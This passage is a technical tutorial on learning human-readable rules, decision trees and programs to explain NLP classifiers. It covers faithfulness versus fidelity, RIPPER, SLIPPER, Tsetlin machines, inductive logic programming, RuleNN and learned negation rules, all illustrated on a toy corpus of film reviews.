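# Rules, decision trees and programs induced as human-readable explanations for language tasks

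## What it means to explain with an induced rule, tree or program

Declarative induction means learning a rule, decision tree or short program that people can read and that explains a language system's predictions. A rule might classify a film review as positive if it contains the word "good" and does not contain the word "not". A decision tree arranges tests like these in branches, and a program runs them as a sequence of instructions. "Induction" means that an algorithm learns the rule, tree or program from labelled texts or from another model's behaviour, whereas in older systems an engineer wrote it by hand. The result can either make the predictions itself or describe a separate model, usually a neural network, whose computation is too large and complex to read.

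The term "declarative induction" comes from Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), who named it as one of five explanation techniques in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*. Of the other four, feature importance scores the parts of an input, such as its words, by their weight in the prediction. A surrogate is a readable model that imitates the outputs of an opaque one. Example-driven methods point to similar texts, and provenance methods show some or all of the steps that led to the answer. For the survey, they searched paper titles from four large conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "interpretability" and "transparent". They found 107 papers, of which 50 were about how a model arrives at its result. Feature importance was the main technique in 29 of the 50, surrogates in 8 and declarative induction in 7. Researchers using declarative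 induction induced simple negation rules through reinforcement learning, algebra programs with written rationales, and explanations of the relationship between two entities in a knowledge graph, among other things.

Seven is probably an undercount. Danilevsky and colleagues note that rule-based models and decision trees were still in use but that researchers seldom presented them as explainable, so a search of titles would miss them. They also assigned each paper a single main technique, and classified one system that learns a readable taxonomy to interpret another model's representations as a surrogate method. Surveys from 2025 mostly leave the category out. Induced rules, trees and programs are missing from the method families compared in *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) and from the taxonomy in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues,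 2025). *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives rule-based networks their own family, but lists only features, examples and natural language as forms of explanation for text.

### One classifier in three forms

A corpus of eight very short film reviews is enough to show what these objects look like.

| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| good plot | not good |
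| good acting | bad plot |
| not bad | bad acting |
| great fun | dull |

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a text, such as "contains the word good". No single predicate of this sort gets more than five of the eight reviews right, because "good" also occurs in "not good" and "bad" also occurs in "not bad". A rule joins predicates with "and", may negate some of them, and attaches a conclusion. It fires on a text that meets all its conditions. Three rules joined by "or" classify the whole corpus correctly:

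- good AND NOT not → positive
- bad AND not → positive
- great → positive
- (if no rule fires → negative)

The coverage of a rule is the set of texts on which it fires, or their share of the data. The first rule covers two reviews here and the other two cover one each. The same classifier written as a decision tree has four tests and five endpoints:

```
contains "great"?
  yes: positive
  no:  contains "not"?
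         yes: contains "bad"?    yes: positive    no: negative
         no:  contains "good"?   yes: positive    no: negative
```

As a program it takes five lines:

```python
def positive(text):
    words = text.split()
    if "great" in words: return True
    if "not" in words: return "bad" in words
    return "good" in words
```

The three forms give the same answer on every possible text. All of them wrongly label "not great" as positive. A reader can find this mistake without running anything, which is much of the appeal of explanations like these.

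### Local or global, self-explaining or post-hoc

Danilevsky and colleagues classify explanations in two ways. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model predicts in general. A self-explaining model produces its explanation while making the prediction, while a post-hoc explanation requires another step after the prediction. The table combines their counts with examples from the toy corpus.

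| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 papers. For "not bad": the rule "bad AND not", which fired | 11 papers. For "not bad": a rule that matches an opaque classifier's answers on variants of that phrase |
| Global | 1 paper. The complete rule set | 3 papers. A tree that imitates an opaque classifier's answers on many texts |

All seven induction papers present self-explaining methods. Six give local explanations and one, the work on negation rules, gives global ones. It is a little surprising that only one is global, since a fixed rule set or tree is the standard example of a model that a person can read as a whole. But several of the six local methods produce a new program for each input, so a reader sees how the system solved one algebra problem and learns little about how it will solve the next.

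Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that a post-hoc method cannot lower the model's accuracy and that investigators can apply it after a system has already caused harm. Building a model that is interpretable by design tends to take separate work for every task, and they report that industry rarely does it. However, a post-hoc explanation may not be true, since a surrogate can reach the same answers as the model it imitates through entirely different mechanisms.

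### Faithfulness, fidelity and three grades of evidence

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

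An explanation can also be useful without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system computes its answers, but people would do better with them than without them because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers.

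Fidelity is a narrower notion and much easier to measure. It applies when the explanation is itself a model that can give answers, as rules, trees and programs can. For an opaque model M, a surrogate E and a set of texts D, Mohammadi and colleagues define it in essence as

$$\text{Fidelity}(E, M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[E(x) = M(x)]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Fidelity is therefore the share of texts on which the surrogate and the model agree. It measures agreement with the model, which may itself be wrong about the texts.

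High fidelity is weaker evidence for an explanation than poor fidelity is against it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity as a test to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A simple counterexample is a classifier that stores the eight toy reviews with their labels and looks each one up. The rule set above has a fidelity of 1 to this classifier on the corpus, even though the classifier never tests for "good" or "not".

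The score also depends on the choice of texts. For example, a second tree might test for "not" first. If "not" is present, the tree gives "positive" only when "bad" is present too. Otherwise, it gives "positive" for "good" or "great". This tree agrees with the rule set on all eight reviews but disagrees on "not great", so adding that phrase to D lowers its fidelity from 1 to 8/9.

Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. Danilevsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for how far an explanation reflects the actual workings of a model, which is faithfulness in the sense above. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is closer to fidelity because it tests behaviour. The test a paper ran is the best guide to what it means by either word.

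Evidence that an induced object explains a model comes in three grades. It is strongest when the object is itself the predictor, because there is then no separate model for it to misdescribe. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use this as the criterion for intrinsic interpretability in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The readable components are part of the computation, so modifying them directly alters the output. Deleting the rule for "great" from the toy rule set, for example, changes the prediction for "great fun" to negative. Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless warn that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of computation, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. For the five-line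 program, the claim is trivial to check because every step compares strings.

The weakest grade of explanation is agreement with the predictor's outputs, which fidelity measures. Agreement may be enough to forecast the model's answers on similar texts, but it doesn't show how the model produces them.

Intervention falls in between. A researcher changes or replaces part of the opaque model and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the researcher switches the lookup table's stored label for "good plot" to negative, the answer for "good plot" changes but the answer for "good acting" does not. A single rule in the rule set covers both phrases, so if the rule set described the table's mechanism, some part of the table would also serve both. No part does, so the explanation fails despite its perfect fidelity. Varying only the input texts is a weaker check, because it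 provides more outputs to compare but leaves the mechanism unchanged.

Gao and colleagues judge that interventions give stronger local faithfulness than other post-hoc methods, but that the results are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that every study report fidelity and a separate test of faithfulness by perturbation or intervention. It may be unrealistic to label an explanation simply "faithful" or "unfaithful". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation of an opaque model is an approximation that must lose information, and that someone will always find an input on which it fails. They would prefer to know how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs.

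### Where a self-explaining model can stay opaque

Even when the rule, tree or program is itself the predictor, a reader may understand less than the clean notation suggests, partly because a neural model may compute the predicates. If a network that decides whether a text contains praise replaces the string test for "good", the first rule becomes "praise AND NOT negated → positive", which looks just as readable. But the network might already return "no praise" for "not good". The second condition would then be redundant, because the "praise" predicate would already account for negation, which its name doesn't indicate.

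*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a program whose steps are small trained networks. One task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds and counts the dogs, picks out and counts the black ones, and compares the two numbers. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so only the steps could go wrong, and experts marked the correct output of each step for 536 examples.

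With the most flexible counting step, the network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, close to the 71.7% of a neural model that used no program. Its steps scored only 0.11 for faithfulness, where the best attainable score was 0.89. In one example, the network correctly rejected the sentence about dogs although its "find" step had missed one of them. Training had rewarded only the final answer, so the counting step could do work meant for "find" and "filter". Using a simpler counting step, giving "find" and "filter" separate training, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each step raised faithfulness to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7%. On questions about written passages, direct training of the intermediate steps cut the faithfulness error from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score from 65.3 to 65.7.

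These scores measure how closely each step's output matches what a person would expect from its name, so they also fall when a step fails to recognise an object. In the image task, "find" averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. Some of the shortfall probably comes from poor recognition rather than from work being done in the wrong step. The effect on a person reading the program is much the same, because the step did not do what its name describes.

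The process that chose the rule or program can also be opaque. Madsen and colleagues call the label "white-box" slightly misleading because often only part of the model is transparent, and a network may produce a readable program through steps that people cannot read. Danilevsky and colleagues discuss a system that answers a mathematical word problem by showing the operations that lead to the result, but not how it derived those operations from the text. They ask, without settling the question, whether a model that displays its program but "conceals the process of inducing the program" is explainable in general or only for some users.

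The answer seems to depend on when the choice is made. If a learning algorithm picks one rule set and then stops, the hidden basis for its choice can affect later predictions only through the rules, which everyone can read. In the toy corpus, "fun" would have served as well as "great", since both words occur only in "great fun". The finished rule set doesn't show why "great" was chosen, but it does determine the prediction for "great plot". If a neural network writes a new program for every input, every prediction involves a hidden choice. A reader can check that the program added 3 and 4 to get 7 without knowing why it added them.

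## Learning if-then rules from labelled text

A rule learner takes labelled texts and a list of predicates, and searches for conjunctions of predicates that separate one label from the rest. It can't try every conjunction, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows over a trillion rules with exactly three conditions, each requiring or forbidding a word. Learners therefore take shortcuts, which affect which rules a reader ends up with.

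### Greedy covering with pruning

One common shortcut is to build a single good rule, set aside the texts it covers, and repeat on the remaining texts. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, used this approach in RIPPER, which researchers still use as a baseline. It builds each rule in four steps:

1. Split the remaining texts at random, with about two-thirds for growing the rule and the rest for pruning it.
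2. Start from an empty rule, which fires on everything, and keep adding the condition with the highest information gain until the rule covers no negative texts in the growing set.
3. Try deleting conditions from the end of the rule, and keep the version that does best on the pruning set.
4. Remove the texts that the finished rule covers.

If the rule covers P positive and N negative texts before the new condition, and p and n after it, the gain is

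$$p\left(\log_2\frac{p}{p+n}-\log_2\frac{P}{P+N}\right)$$

This favours conditions that raise the share of positive texts without losing too many of them. The toy corpus of eight film reviews is too small to spare any texts for a pruning set, so the learner uses all eight to grow rules. "Great" keeps one positive review and no negative ones, for a gain of 1, while "good" keeps two positive reviews and one negative one, for a gain of 0.83. The learner picks "great", or "fun", which ties with it, and sets aside the review "great fun". Among the other seven reviews, "good" has the highest gain at 1.27, and adding "NOT not" excludes "not good". The learner then forms "not AND bad" from the last positive review. These are the three rules of the toy rule set.

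The result depends on whether the learner may use negated conditions. In their comparison of text classifiers in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, Cohen and Singer (1999) describe RIPPER's rules for text as sets of words that must all occur in the document. Without the condition "NOT not", the learner can exclude reviews containing "not good" only by also requiring "plot" or "acting", so it produces the rules "good AND plot" and "good AND acting". This longer rule set still classifies all eight reviews correctly, but it labels "good story" as negative.

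A rule set can usually reach perfect accuracy on its training texts if it adds enough narrow rules, so RIPPER needs a stopping criterion. It uses description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and list their mistakes. The version in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, stops adding rules once this total is 64 bits above the smallest total so far. RIPPER then revisits each rule, growing a replacement from scratch and an extension of the existing rule, and keeps whichever of the original, the replacement and the extension gives the shortest description.

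With more than two classes, RIPPER learns an ordered list of rules, starting with the rarest class and using the most common class as the default. Each rule applies only to texts that no earlier rule matched, so a person who reads a later rule in isolation may misunderstand it.

Cohen reported that RIPPER's error rates were no higher than those of C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from a decision tree, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. RIPPER's running time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, whereas that of an earlier pruning method grew with the fourth power of that number. RIPPER could process noisy datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. Its main weakness is that each round leaves fewer positive texts for the next. The last rule in the toy example is based on a single review, and in a real corpus such a rule could easily reflect a coincidence that pruning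 doesn't remove.

### Boosted rules

Cohen and Singer (1999), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, considered the most accurate rule learners of the time complex and poorly understood in formal terms. Their own learner, SLIPPER, grows and prunes each rule much as RIPPER does but keeps every text in the training set. It uses boosting, which gives each text a weight and, after each round, lowers the weights of the texts that the new rule classifies correctly. Later rules therefore concentrate on texts that earlier rules missed.

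Suppose that a rule R covers positive texts with a total weight of W₊ and negative texts with a total weight of W₋, out of n texts. SLIPPER gives the rule the confidence

$$C_R=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{W_+ + \frac{1}{2n}}{W_- + \frac{1}{2n}}$$

The term 1/(2n) keeps the confidence finite when the rule covers no negative texts. The weight D(i) of each text then changes to

$$D'(i)=\begin{cases}D(i)\,e^{-y_iC_R}/Z & \text{if } R \text{ covers text } i\\ D(i)/Z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

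where y is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. Apart from the smoothing, this confidence is the value that makes Z as small as possible, which earlier theoretical work on boosting had shown to be the right target for reducing training error.

In the toy corpus, each of the eight reviews starts with a weight of 0.125. Suppose that the rule builder returns "good AND NOT not". It covers two reviews, both positive, so W₊ is 0.25 and W₋ is 0. The smoothing term is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the confidence is

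$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.25+0.0625}{0.0625}=\frac{1}{2}\ln 5\approx 0.80$$

The covered reviews have their weights divided by the square root of 5, and rescaling then raises all the weights slightly.

| Reviews | Old weight | Before rescaling | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| good plot, good acting | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| each of the other six | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.145 |

"Great fun" and "not bad" now each count for more than twice as much as "good plot". If the next two rules are "great" and "bad AND not", their confidences are about 0.60 and 0.62. SLIPPER also has a default rule, which covers every text and is the only rule that may have a negative confidence. If it were added at this point, its confidence would be about −0.31.

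To classify a text, SLIPPER adds up the confidences of the rules that fire and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. "Good plot" gets 0.80 − 0.31 = 0.49, while "dull" gets only the default −0.31. "Not great" gets 0.60 − 0.31 = 0.29, so SLIPPER wrongly predicts "positive", as the unweighted rule set did. A reader has only a few numbers to add because rules that don't fire contribute nothing, whereas in ordinary boosting every component contributes to every prediction.

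The search for each rule is still greedy. SLIPPER adds the condition that most increases √W₊ − √W₋. On the starting weights, "good AND NOT not" scores 0.50 and "great" scores 0.35, but "good" alone scores 0.15. A learner that adds one condition at a time would therefore choose "great" and miss the better rule in that round. Negated conditions can also make a high score misleading. "NOT bad AND NOT dull AND NOT not" scores 0.61 because it covers three positive reviews and no negative ones, but it would fire on almost any new review as short as these, since short texts lack most words.

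Cohen and Singer tested SLIPPER on 32 two-class problems, choosing the number of rounds, up to 100, by cross-validation on the training data. Its average error was 15.9%, compared with 16.7% for RIPPER and 17.0% for C4.5rules. It beat RIPPER on 20 problems and C4.5rules on 22, with rule sets about as large as those of C4.5rules. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) ran 12 interpretable learners on eight tabular datasets. SLIPPER was still the strongest, and it needed an average of about nine rules for 2,000 examples. Most of this evidence comes from tables of attributes rather than text. On five text datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that rules written by a language model had substantially lower error than SLIPPER's.

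### Clauses that vote: the Tsetlin machine

Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced the Tsetlin machine in 2018. It learns many conjunctions, called clauses, at the same time through small random adjustments. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on text. The input records which words are present and which are absent. Each word gives two literals, such as "good" and "NOT good", and each clause has a separate counter for every literal. The counter runs from 1 to 2N. The clause leaves the literal out when the counter is at N or below, and includes it when the counter is above N.

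Training moves these counters up or down one state at a time. For a clause that votes in favour of a class, texts from that class trigger Type I feedback and other texts trigger Type II feedback. The user-set parameter s controls how often the counters move under Type I feedback.

| Clause fires? | Literal true of the text? | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | towards inclusion, with probability (s−1)/s | no change |
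| yes | no | towards exclusion, with probability 1/s | towards inclusion, always |
| no | either | towards exclusion, with probability 1/s | no change |

Type I feedback makes a clause describe the texts it fires on in more detail, and gradually strips literals from clauses that don't fire. A larger s slows the stripping, so clauses become longer and more specific. Type II feedback is less intuitive. When a clause fires on a text of the wrong class, the machine pushes literals that are false of that text into the clause, because including any one of them would have prevented the error. (Gao, Yadav and colleagues describe this in prose as weakening literals that are already included, but the probabilities they list work in the way described here.)

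For example, suppose a clause for positive reviews contains only "good". It fires on the negative review "not good", so the counters for "NOT not", "plot", "acting" and every other false literal move one state towards inclusion. If "NOT not" is included, the clause stops firing on "not good" but still fires on "good plot" and "good acting", and Type I feedback reinforces it. If "plot" is included as well, the clause no longer fires on "good acting", and Type I feedback from that review pushes "plot" back towards exclusion.

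Half of the clauses for each class vote for it and the other half vote against it. A class's score is the number of firing clauses in favour minus the number against, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Granmo's design also makes feedback rarer as the vote approaches a preset target, which leaves some clauses free to learn other patterns.

A Tsetlin machine predicts entirely by looking up words and counting votes, so it is self-explaining in the strict sense. However, a reader may face hundreds of clauses, many consisting mostly of words that must be absent, and a long list of absent words explains a prediction poorly. Gao, Yadav and colleagues removed these negated literals from one stage of their system, partly to make the clauses easier to interpret. They also note that a Tsetlin machine often fails to connect related words unless the training texts show the connection,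 so they used a language model to generate texts that do.

### Why classical logic learners fail on noisy labels

The rules so far test a text as a whole. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules in first-order logic, which can also refer to things inside the text and to relations between them. A rule might require a sentence to contain an action whose object is a notice, without specifying which action.

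A classical ILP system receives background facts B, positive examples and negative examples, and must find a set of rules R such that B and R together imply every positive example and no negative example. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) explains that a single wrong label can therefore prevent the system from finding the intended rules. If someone mislabels "good plot" as negative in the toy corpus, the system can no longer use "good AND NOT not", which now covers a negative example, and has to use something like "good AND acting" instead. If the same review appears twice with opposite labels, no rule set meets the requirement and the system returns nothing. RIPPER, SLIPPER and the Tsetlin machine avoid this problem because they accept some mistakes on the training texts.

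Real text datasets contain many wrong or debatable labels. Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*, ran the classical ILP system Metagol on 15 sentence-labelling tasks, and it learned no rules for any. A noise-tolerant version learned rules for ten, but most of the rules were poor.

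Evans and Grefenstette replaced the strict requirement with an error to minimise. Their system generates candidate rules from a template, gives each a weight, and derives conclusions using all the weighted rules. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the method of small corrections also used to train neural networks. A mislabelled example adds to the total error but doesn't rule out any hypothesis. They tested the system on small logical tasks such as finding the predecessor of a number or identifying a son in a family tree. With 10% of the examples mislabelled, the mean squared error was zero to three decimal places on four of six tasks, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% mislabelled, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

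This approach needs a lot of memory because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with their length, as Yang and Song (2019) point out in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*. When Sen and colleagues tried Evans and Grefenstette's method on sentences from legal contracts, they could learn at most two rules with two conditions each.

### Rules over sentence structure, trained by gradient descent

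Sen and colleagues designed RuleNN to learn longer rules about sentences. A parser first identifies the actions in a sentence and who does what to whom. In "Notices may be transmitted electronically, by registered mail", it finds the action "transmit" with "notices" as its object. It also wrongly finds an action, "register", in "registered mail". The predicates then test each action. Some look up the verb, its subject or its object in a dictionary of related words, while others check grammatical properties such as tense, voice and polarity (whether the statement is negated). One learned rule labels a sentence as communication if it contains an action with the verb "inform" or "transmit" and the object "notice".

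RuleNN learns such a rule by filling a fixed number of slots. Each slot starts as a mixture of all the predicates, with non-negative weights α that add up to 1. A rule with m slots multiplies the slot values, so its value is high only if every slot has a high value. With k rules, the score of a sentence x is

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_{j\le k}\;\max_{a\in x}\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\alpha^{\,j}_{i,p}\,p(a)$$

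Here a ranges over the actions in the sentence, and p(a) is 1 if predicate p holds for action a and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum over actions stands for "there is an action such that", and the maximum over rules stands for "or". For example, suppose one slot puts a weight of 0.8 on "the verb is inform or transmit" and another puts 0.9 on "the object is notice", with the remaining weight on predicates that are false here. The sentence about notices then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because the score changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can shift each slot towards the predicates that reduce the error.

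After training, an extraction step checks every combination of one predicate per slot. It keeps a combination as a rule if the product of its weights is above zero and it holds for at least one training example. In theory, the function that produces the weights never outputs exactly zero, so which rules qualify depends partly on rounding. For the label "communication", this step returned 188 rules.

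Sen and colleagues evaluated RuleNN on two datasets, Contracts and TREC. Contracts has nine labels, with 28,174 training sentences from IBM's contracts and 1,259 test sentences from other companies' contracts. TREC has about 5,800 short questions in six classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every sentence with a given label above every sentence without it. The table shows their scores averaged over the labels.

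| Method | Input | Contracts | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoostSRL (learns weighted rules) | predicates | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| NeuralLP (learns chains of relations) | predicates | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| MINet (opaque network) | predicates | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| RuleNN | predicates | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| BiLSTM (opaque network) | words | 0.77 | 0.99 |

RuleNN matched the word-based network on contracts and had the higher score on six of the nine labels, though the paper's text gives the number as four. It was far behind on TREC. MINet, an opaque network with the same predicates, did even worse, which suggests that the rule format didn't cause the gap. More likely, the predicates omit something about short questions that a network can learn from the words. The contracts result also depended partly on dictionaries that people wrote by hand for that dataset.

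The extracted rules differ somewhat from the model that produced these scores, because RuleNN's network computes a weighted score, while the extracted logic assigns the label if any rule holds. *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tool for experts to edit such rules, reports results for the 188 communication rules on the test contracts. With their weights, the rules reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.67. A subset of the best individual rules, its size tuned on the training data, reached only 0.41, slightly below the 0.44 of a word-based network. Yang and colleagues were looking for rules without weights, so the weights probably account for some of the gap, though selecting rules one by one may also have produced a poor combination. Users can read the extracted rules in full, but they need to measure the rules' accuracy separately.

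The multiplication in RuleNN causes another difficulty. If four conditions each have a value of 0.9, their product is 0.66, so a rule can look doubtful even though every condition is nearly certain. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, let the learner adjust the meaning of "and" within limits. A logical neural network computes a conjunction as

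$$\beta-\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)$$

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. It learns β and the non-negative weights w, subject to constraints that depend on a threshold α. If every input is at least α, the output must be at least α. If any input is at most 1 − α, the output must be at most 1 − α. For two conditions and α = 0.8, the values β = 1.4 and w = 1.5 satisfy the constraints exactly. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.8, whereas multiplication would give 0.64, and inputs of 1 and 0.2 give 0.2. Longer rules need a stricter threshold. With four conditions, the constraints have a solution only if α is above 0.8.

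Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues also changed how the network selects predicates, so that a weight can reach exactly zero and the learned rule contains fewer predicates. They tested the method on filling in missing facts in knowledge bases rather than on text. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Knowledge base | Logical neural network | Best other rule learner |
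|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 81.9 | 70.3 |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| FB15K-237 (general facts) | 30.7 | 28.8 |

One learned rule infers that a person speaks a language if it is spoken in the country of their nationality. Another infers the region of a film's release from the place where a crew member got married. Both are easy to read and presumably reflect real patterns in the data, but most people would see only the nationality rule as giving a reason for its conclusion.

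### Learning where a negation ends

In all of these systems, the designers decide in advance how negation enters the rules. In *Learning Interpretable Negation Rules via Weak Supervision at Document Level*, Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann (2019) instead learned which words a negation affects. The usual way to train such a system is to have people mark the negated words, but people disagree about which words those are. When two raters marked 500 sentences from film reviews, they agreed on only 50.2% of the words that at least one of them had marked.

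Pröllochs and colleagues used only the rating of each whole document. Their system reads from left to right and labels each word as negated or not negated, knowing only the word itself and its decision about the previous word. A standard routine then counts positive and negative words, with the polarity of every negated word reversed. At the end of the document, the system receives a reward equal to the reduction in error compared with ignoring negation:

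$$|y-S_0|-|y-S_\pi|$$

Here y is the document's rating, S₀ is the sentiment predicted without negation handling, and S_π is the sentiment predicted with the system's current decisions. A small bonus of 0.005 for each word left unnegated discourages needless reversals. Through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), the system builds a table with a value for each decision in each situation. In each situation, the rule is to take the decision with the higher value.

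For "this beautiful movie isn't good but fantastic", the table gives these values from "isn't" onwards:

| Word | Previous word negated? | Value of negating | Value of not negating |
|---|---|---|---|
| isn't | no | 0.070 | 0.046 |
| good | yes | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| but | yes | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| fantastic | no | −0.018 | 0.171 |

The negation starts at "isn't", covers "good" and ends at "but". Pröllochs and colleagues compared the learned table against seven fixed rules, such as treating the next four words as negated, and against no negation handling. The figures are mean squared errors on held-out documents.

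| Data | No negation handling | Best fixed rule | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.862 |
| Airport reviews | 0.742 | 0.713 | 0.680 |
| Financial announcements | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Compared with the best fixed rule, the learned rules reduced error by about 4.6% on both kinds of review, but by only 0.2% on financial announcements, where the target was the abnormal return on the company's stock. On film reviews, a model trained on the raters' word-level marks had 5.8% higher error than the learned rules.

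It's less clear that the system learned negation as people understand it. According to the paper's supplement, the system's decisions matched one rater's on 19% of the marked words and the other's on 25%, while the raters matched each other on 50%. These percentages leave out the words that everyone considered unnegated, which makes agreement look lower, but the system's are still far below the raters'. Because the reward depends only on the sentiment score, the system may also reverse words for reasons unrelated to negation. For example, it may reverse a positive word because that word tends to occur in bad reviews.

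A readable table lets people check for this. In the supplement's example "it's not an original tale", the system is said to negate only "original". But each decision depends only on the current word and the previous decision. If the system left "an" unnegated, its input at "original" would be the same as in "it's an original tale", so it would negate the word there too. Either the example omits some of the negation marks, or the table negates "original" whenever the preceding word is unnegated. Looking up one entry would show which. In a follow-up paper, *Negation scope detection for sentiment analysis*, Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020) used the table to test statistically which words act as negations.

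### What the predicates leave out

A learner can only build rules from the predicates it has. RIPPER, SLIPPER and the Tsetlin machine usually represent a text by which words occur in it, ignoring their order. "The seller must notify the buyer" and "the buyer must notify the seller" then look identical, and the learner cannot find a rule that separates them, however much training data it has. RuleNN can separate these sentences because one of its predicates can test who performs the action. However, it depends on a parser, and when the parser misidentifies an action, the rule tests the wrong thing. Each RuleNN rule also tests only one action, with no predicate for whether one action comes before another or whether a later sentence cancels an earlier one.

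Vocabulary is a separate problem, because a rule about "great" does not cover "superb" unless "superb" gets its own rule or someone puts both words in the same dictionary. Dictionaries work for narrow domains such as contracts, where experts can list most of the relevant verbs. They are harder to write for film reviews, and no word list captures the boredom in "I checked my watch twice". A neural network could supply a predicate such as "expresses boredom", but the predicate might cover more or less than its name suggests. When learners restricted to words and parsed actions lack a predicate, they often produce a long list of narrow rules, like "good AND plot" and "good AND acting" in the toy corpus, that together approximate the one condition they could not express.

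## Learning decision trees over text

A decision tree uses the same predicates as a rule set but arranges them so that every text follows exactly one path from the first test to a label. Each path is a rule, and only one rule applies to any given text, so a reader never has to add up votes or work out which rule takes priority. But every text goes through the first test, so a poor choice of that test affects the whole tree.

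### Growing and pruning

Standard learners build a tree greedily from the top. At each node, the learner tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the search on the two groups of texts that result. ID3, a tree learner from 1986, measures separation with entropy. If a share p_c of the texts in a group S has label c, the entropy in bits is

$$H(S)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

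Entropy is 0 when all the texts have the same label and 1 when two labels are equally common. The information gain of a test is the amount by which it lowers the average entropy:

$$\text{Gain}=H(S)-\frac{|S_{yes}|}{|S|}H(S_{yes})-\frac{|S_{no}|}{|S|}H(S_{no})$$

The toy corpus has four positive and four negative reviews, so its entropy is 1 bit. "Good" occurs in two positive reviews and one negative one (0.918 bits), which leaves two positive and three negative reviews without it (0.971 bits). The gain from splitting on "good" is 1 − 3/8 × 0.918 − 5/8 × 0.971, or about 0.05 bits. "Not" occurs in one review of each label and leaves three of each, so its gain is zero. The highest gain is only 0.14 bits, for "great", "fun" and "dull", which each occur in a single review.

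Most of the systems below build on CART, a learner from 1984 that uses Gini impurity instead of entropy. Gini impurity is 1 − Σp_c², the chance that two texts drawn at random from the group (with replacement) have different labels. The word "not" scores zero on this measure too.

Starting from "great", a greedy learner can grow this tree:

```
contains "great"?
  yes: positive
  no:  contains "good"?
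         yes: contains "not"?   yes: negative    no: positive
         no:  contains "not"?   yes: positive    no: negative
```

Growth stops at a node when all its texts share a label, when too few texts remain, when the tree reaches a maximum depth, or when no test improves the separation. The node then becomes a leaf and predicts its most common label.

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure has usually learned some coincidences, so many learners prune it afterwards by replacing branches with leaves. CART looks for the pruned tree with the smallest value of (mistakes) + α × (leaves), and chooses α by testing on texts it didn't use to grow the tree. The tree above has five leaves and makes no mistakes, while a single leaf would make four. Each extra leaf therefore corrects only one mistake, so any α above 1 prunes the tree to a single leaf, which seems reasonable given that the tree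 was learned from only eight reviews.

### Why a greedy tree overlooks "not"

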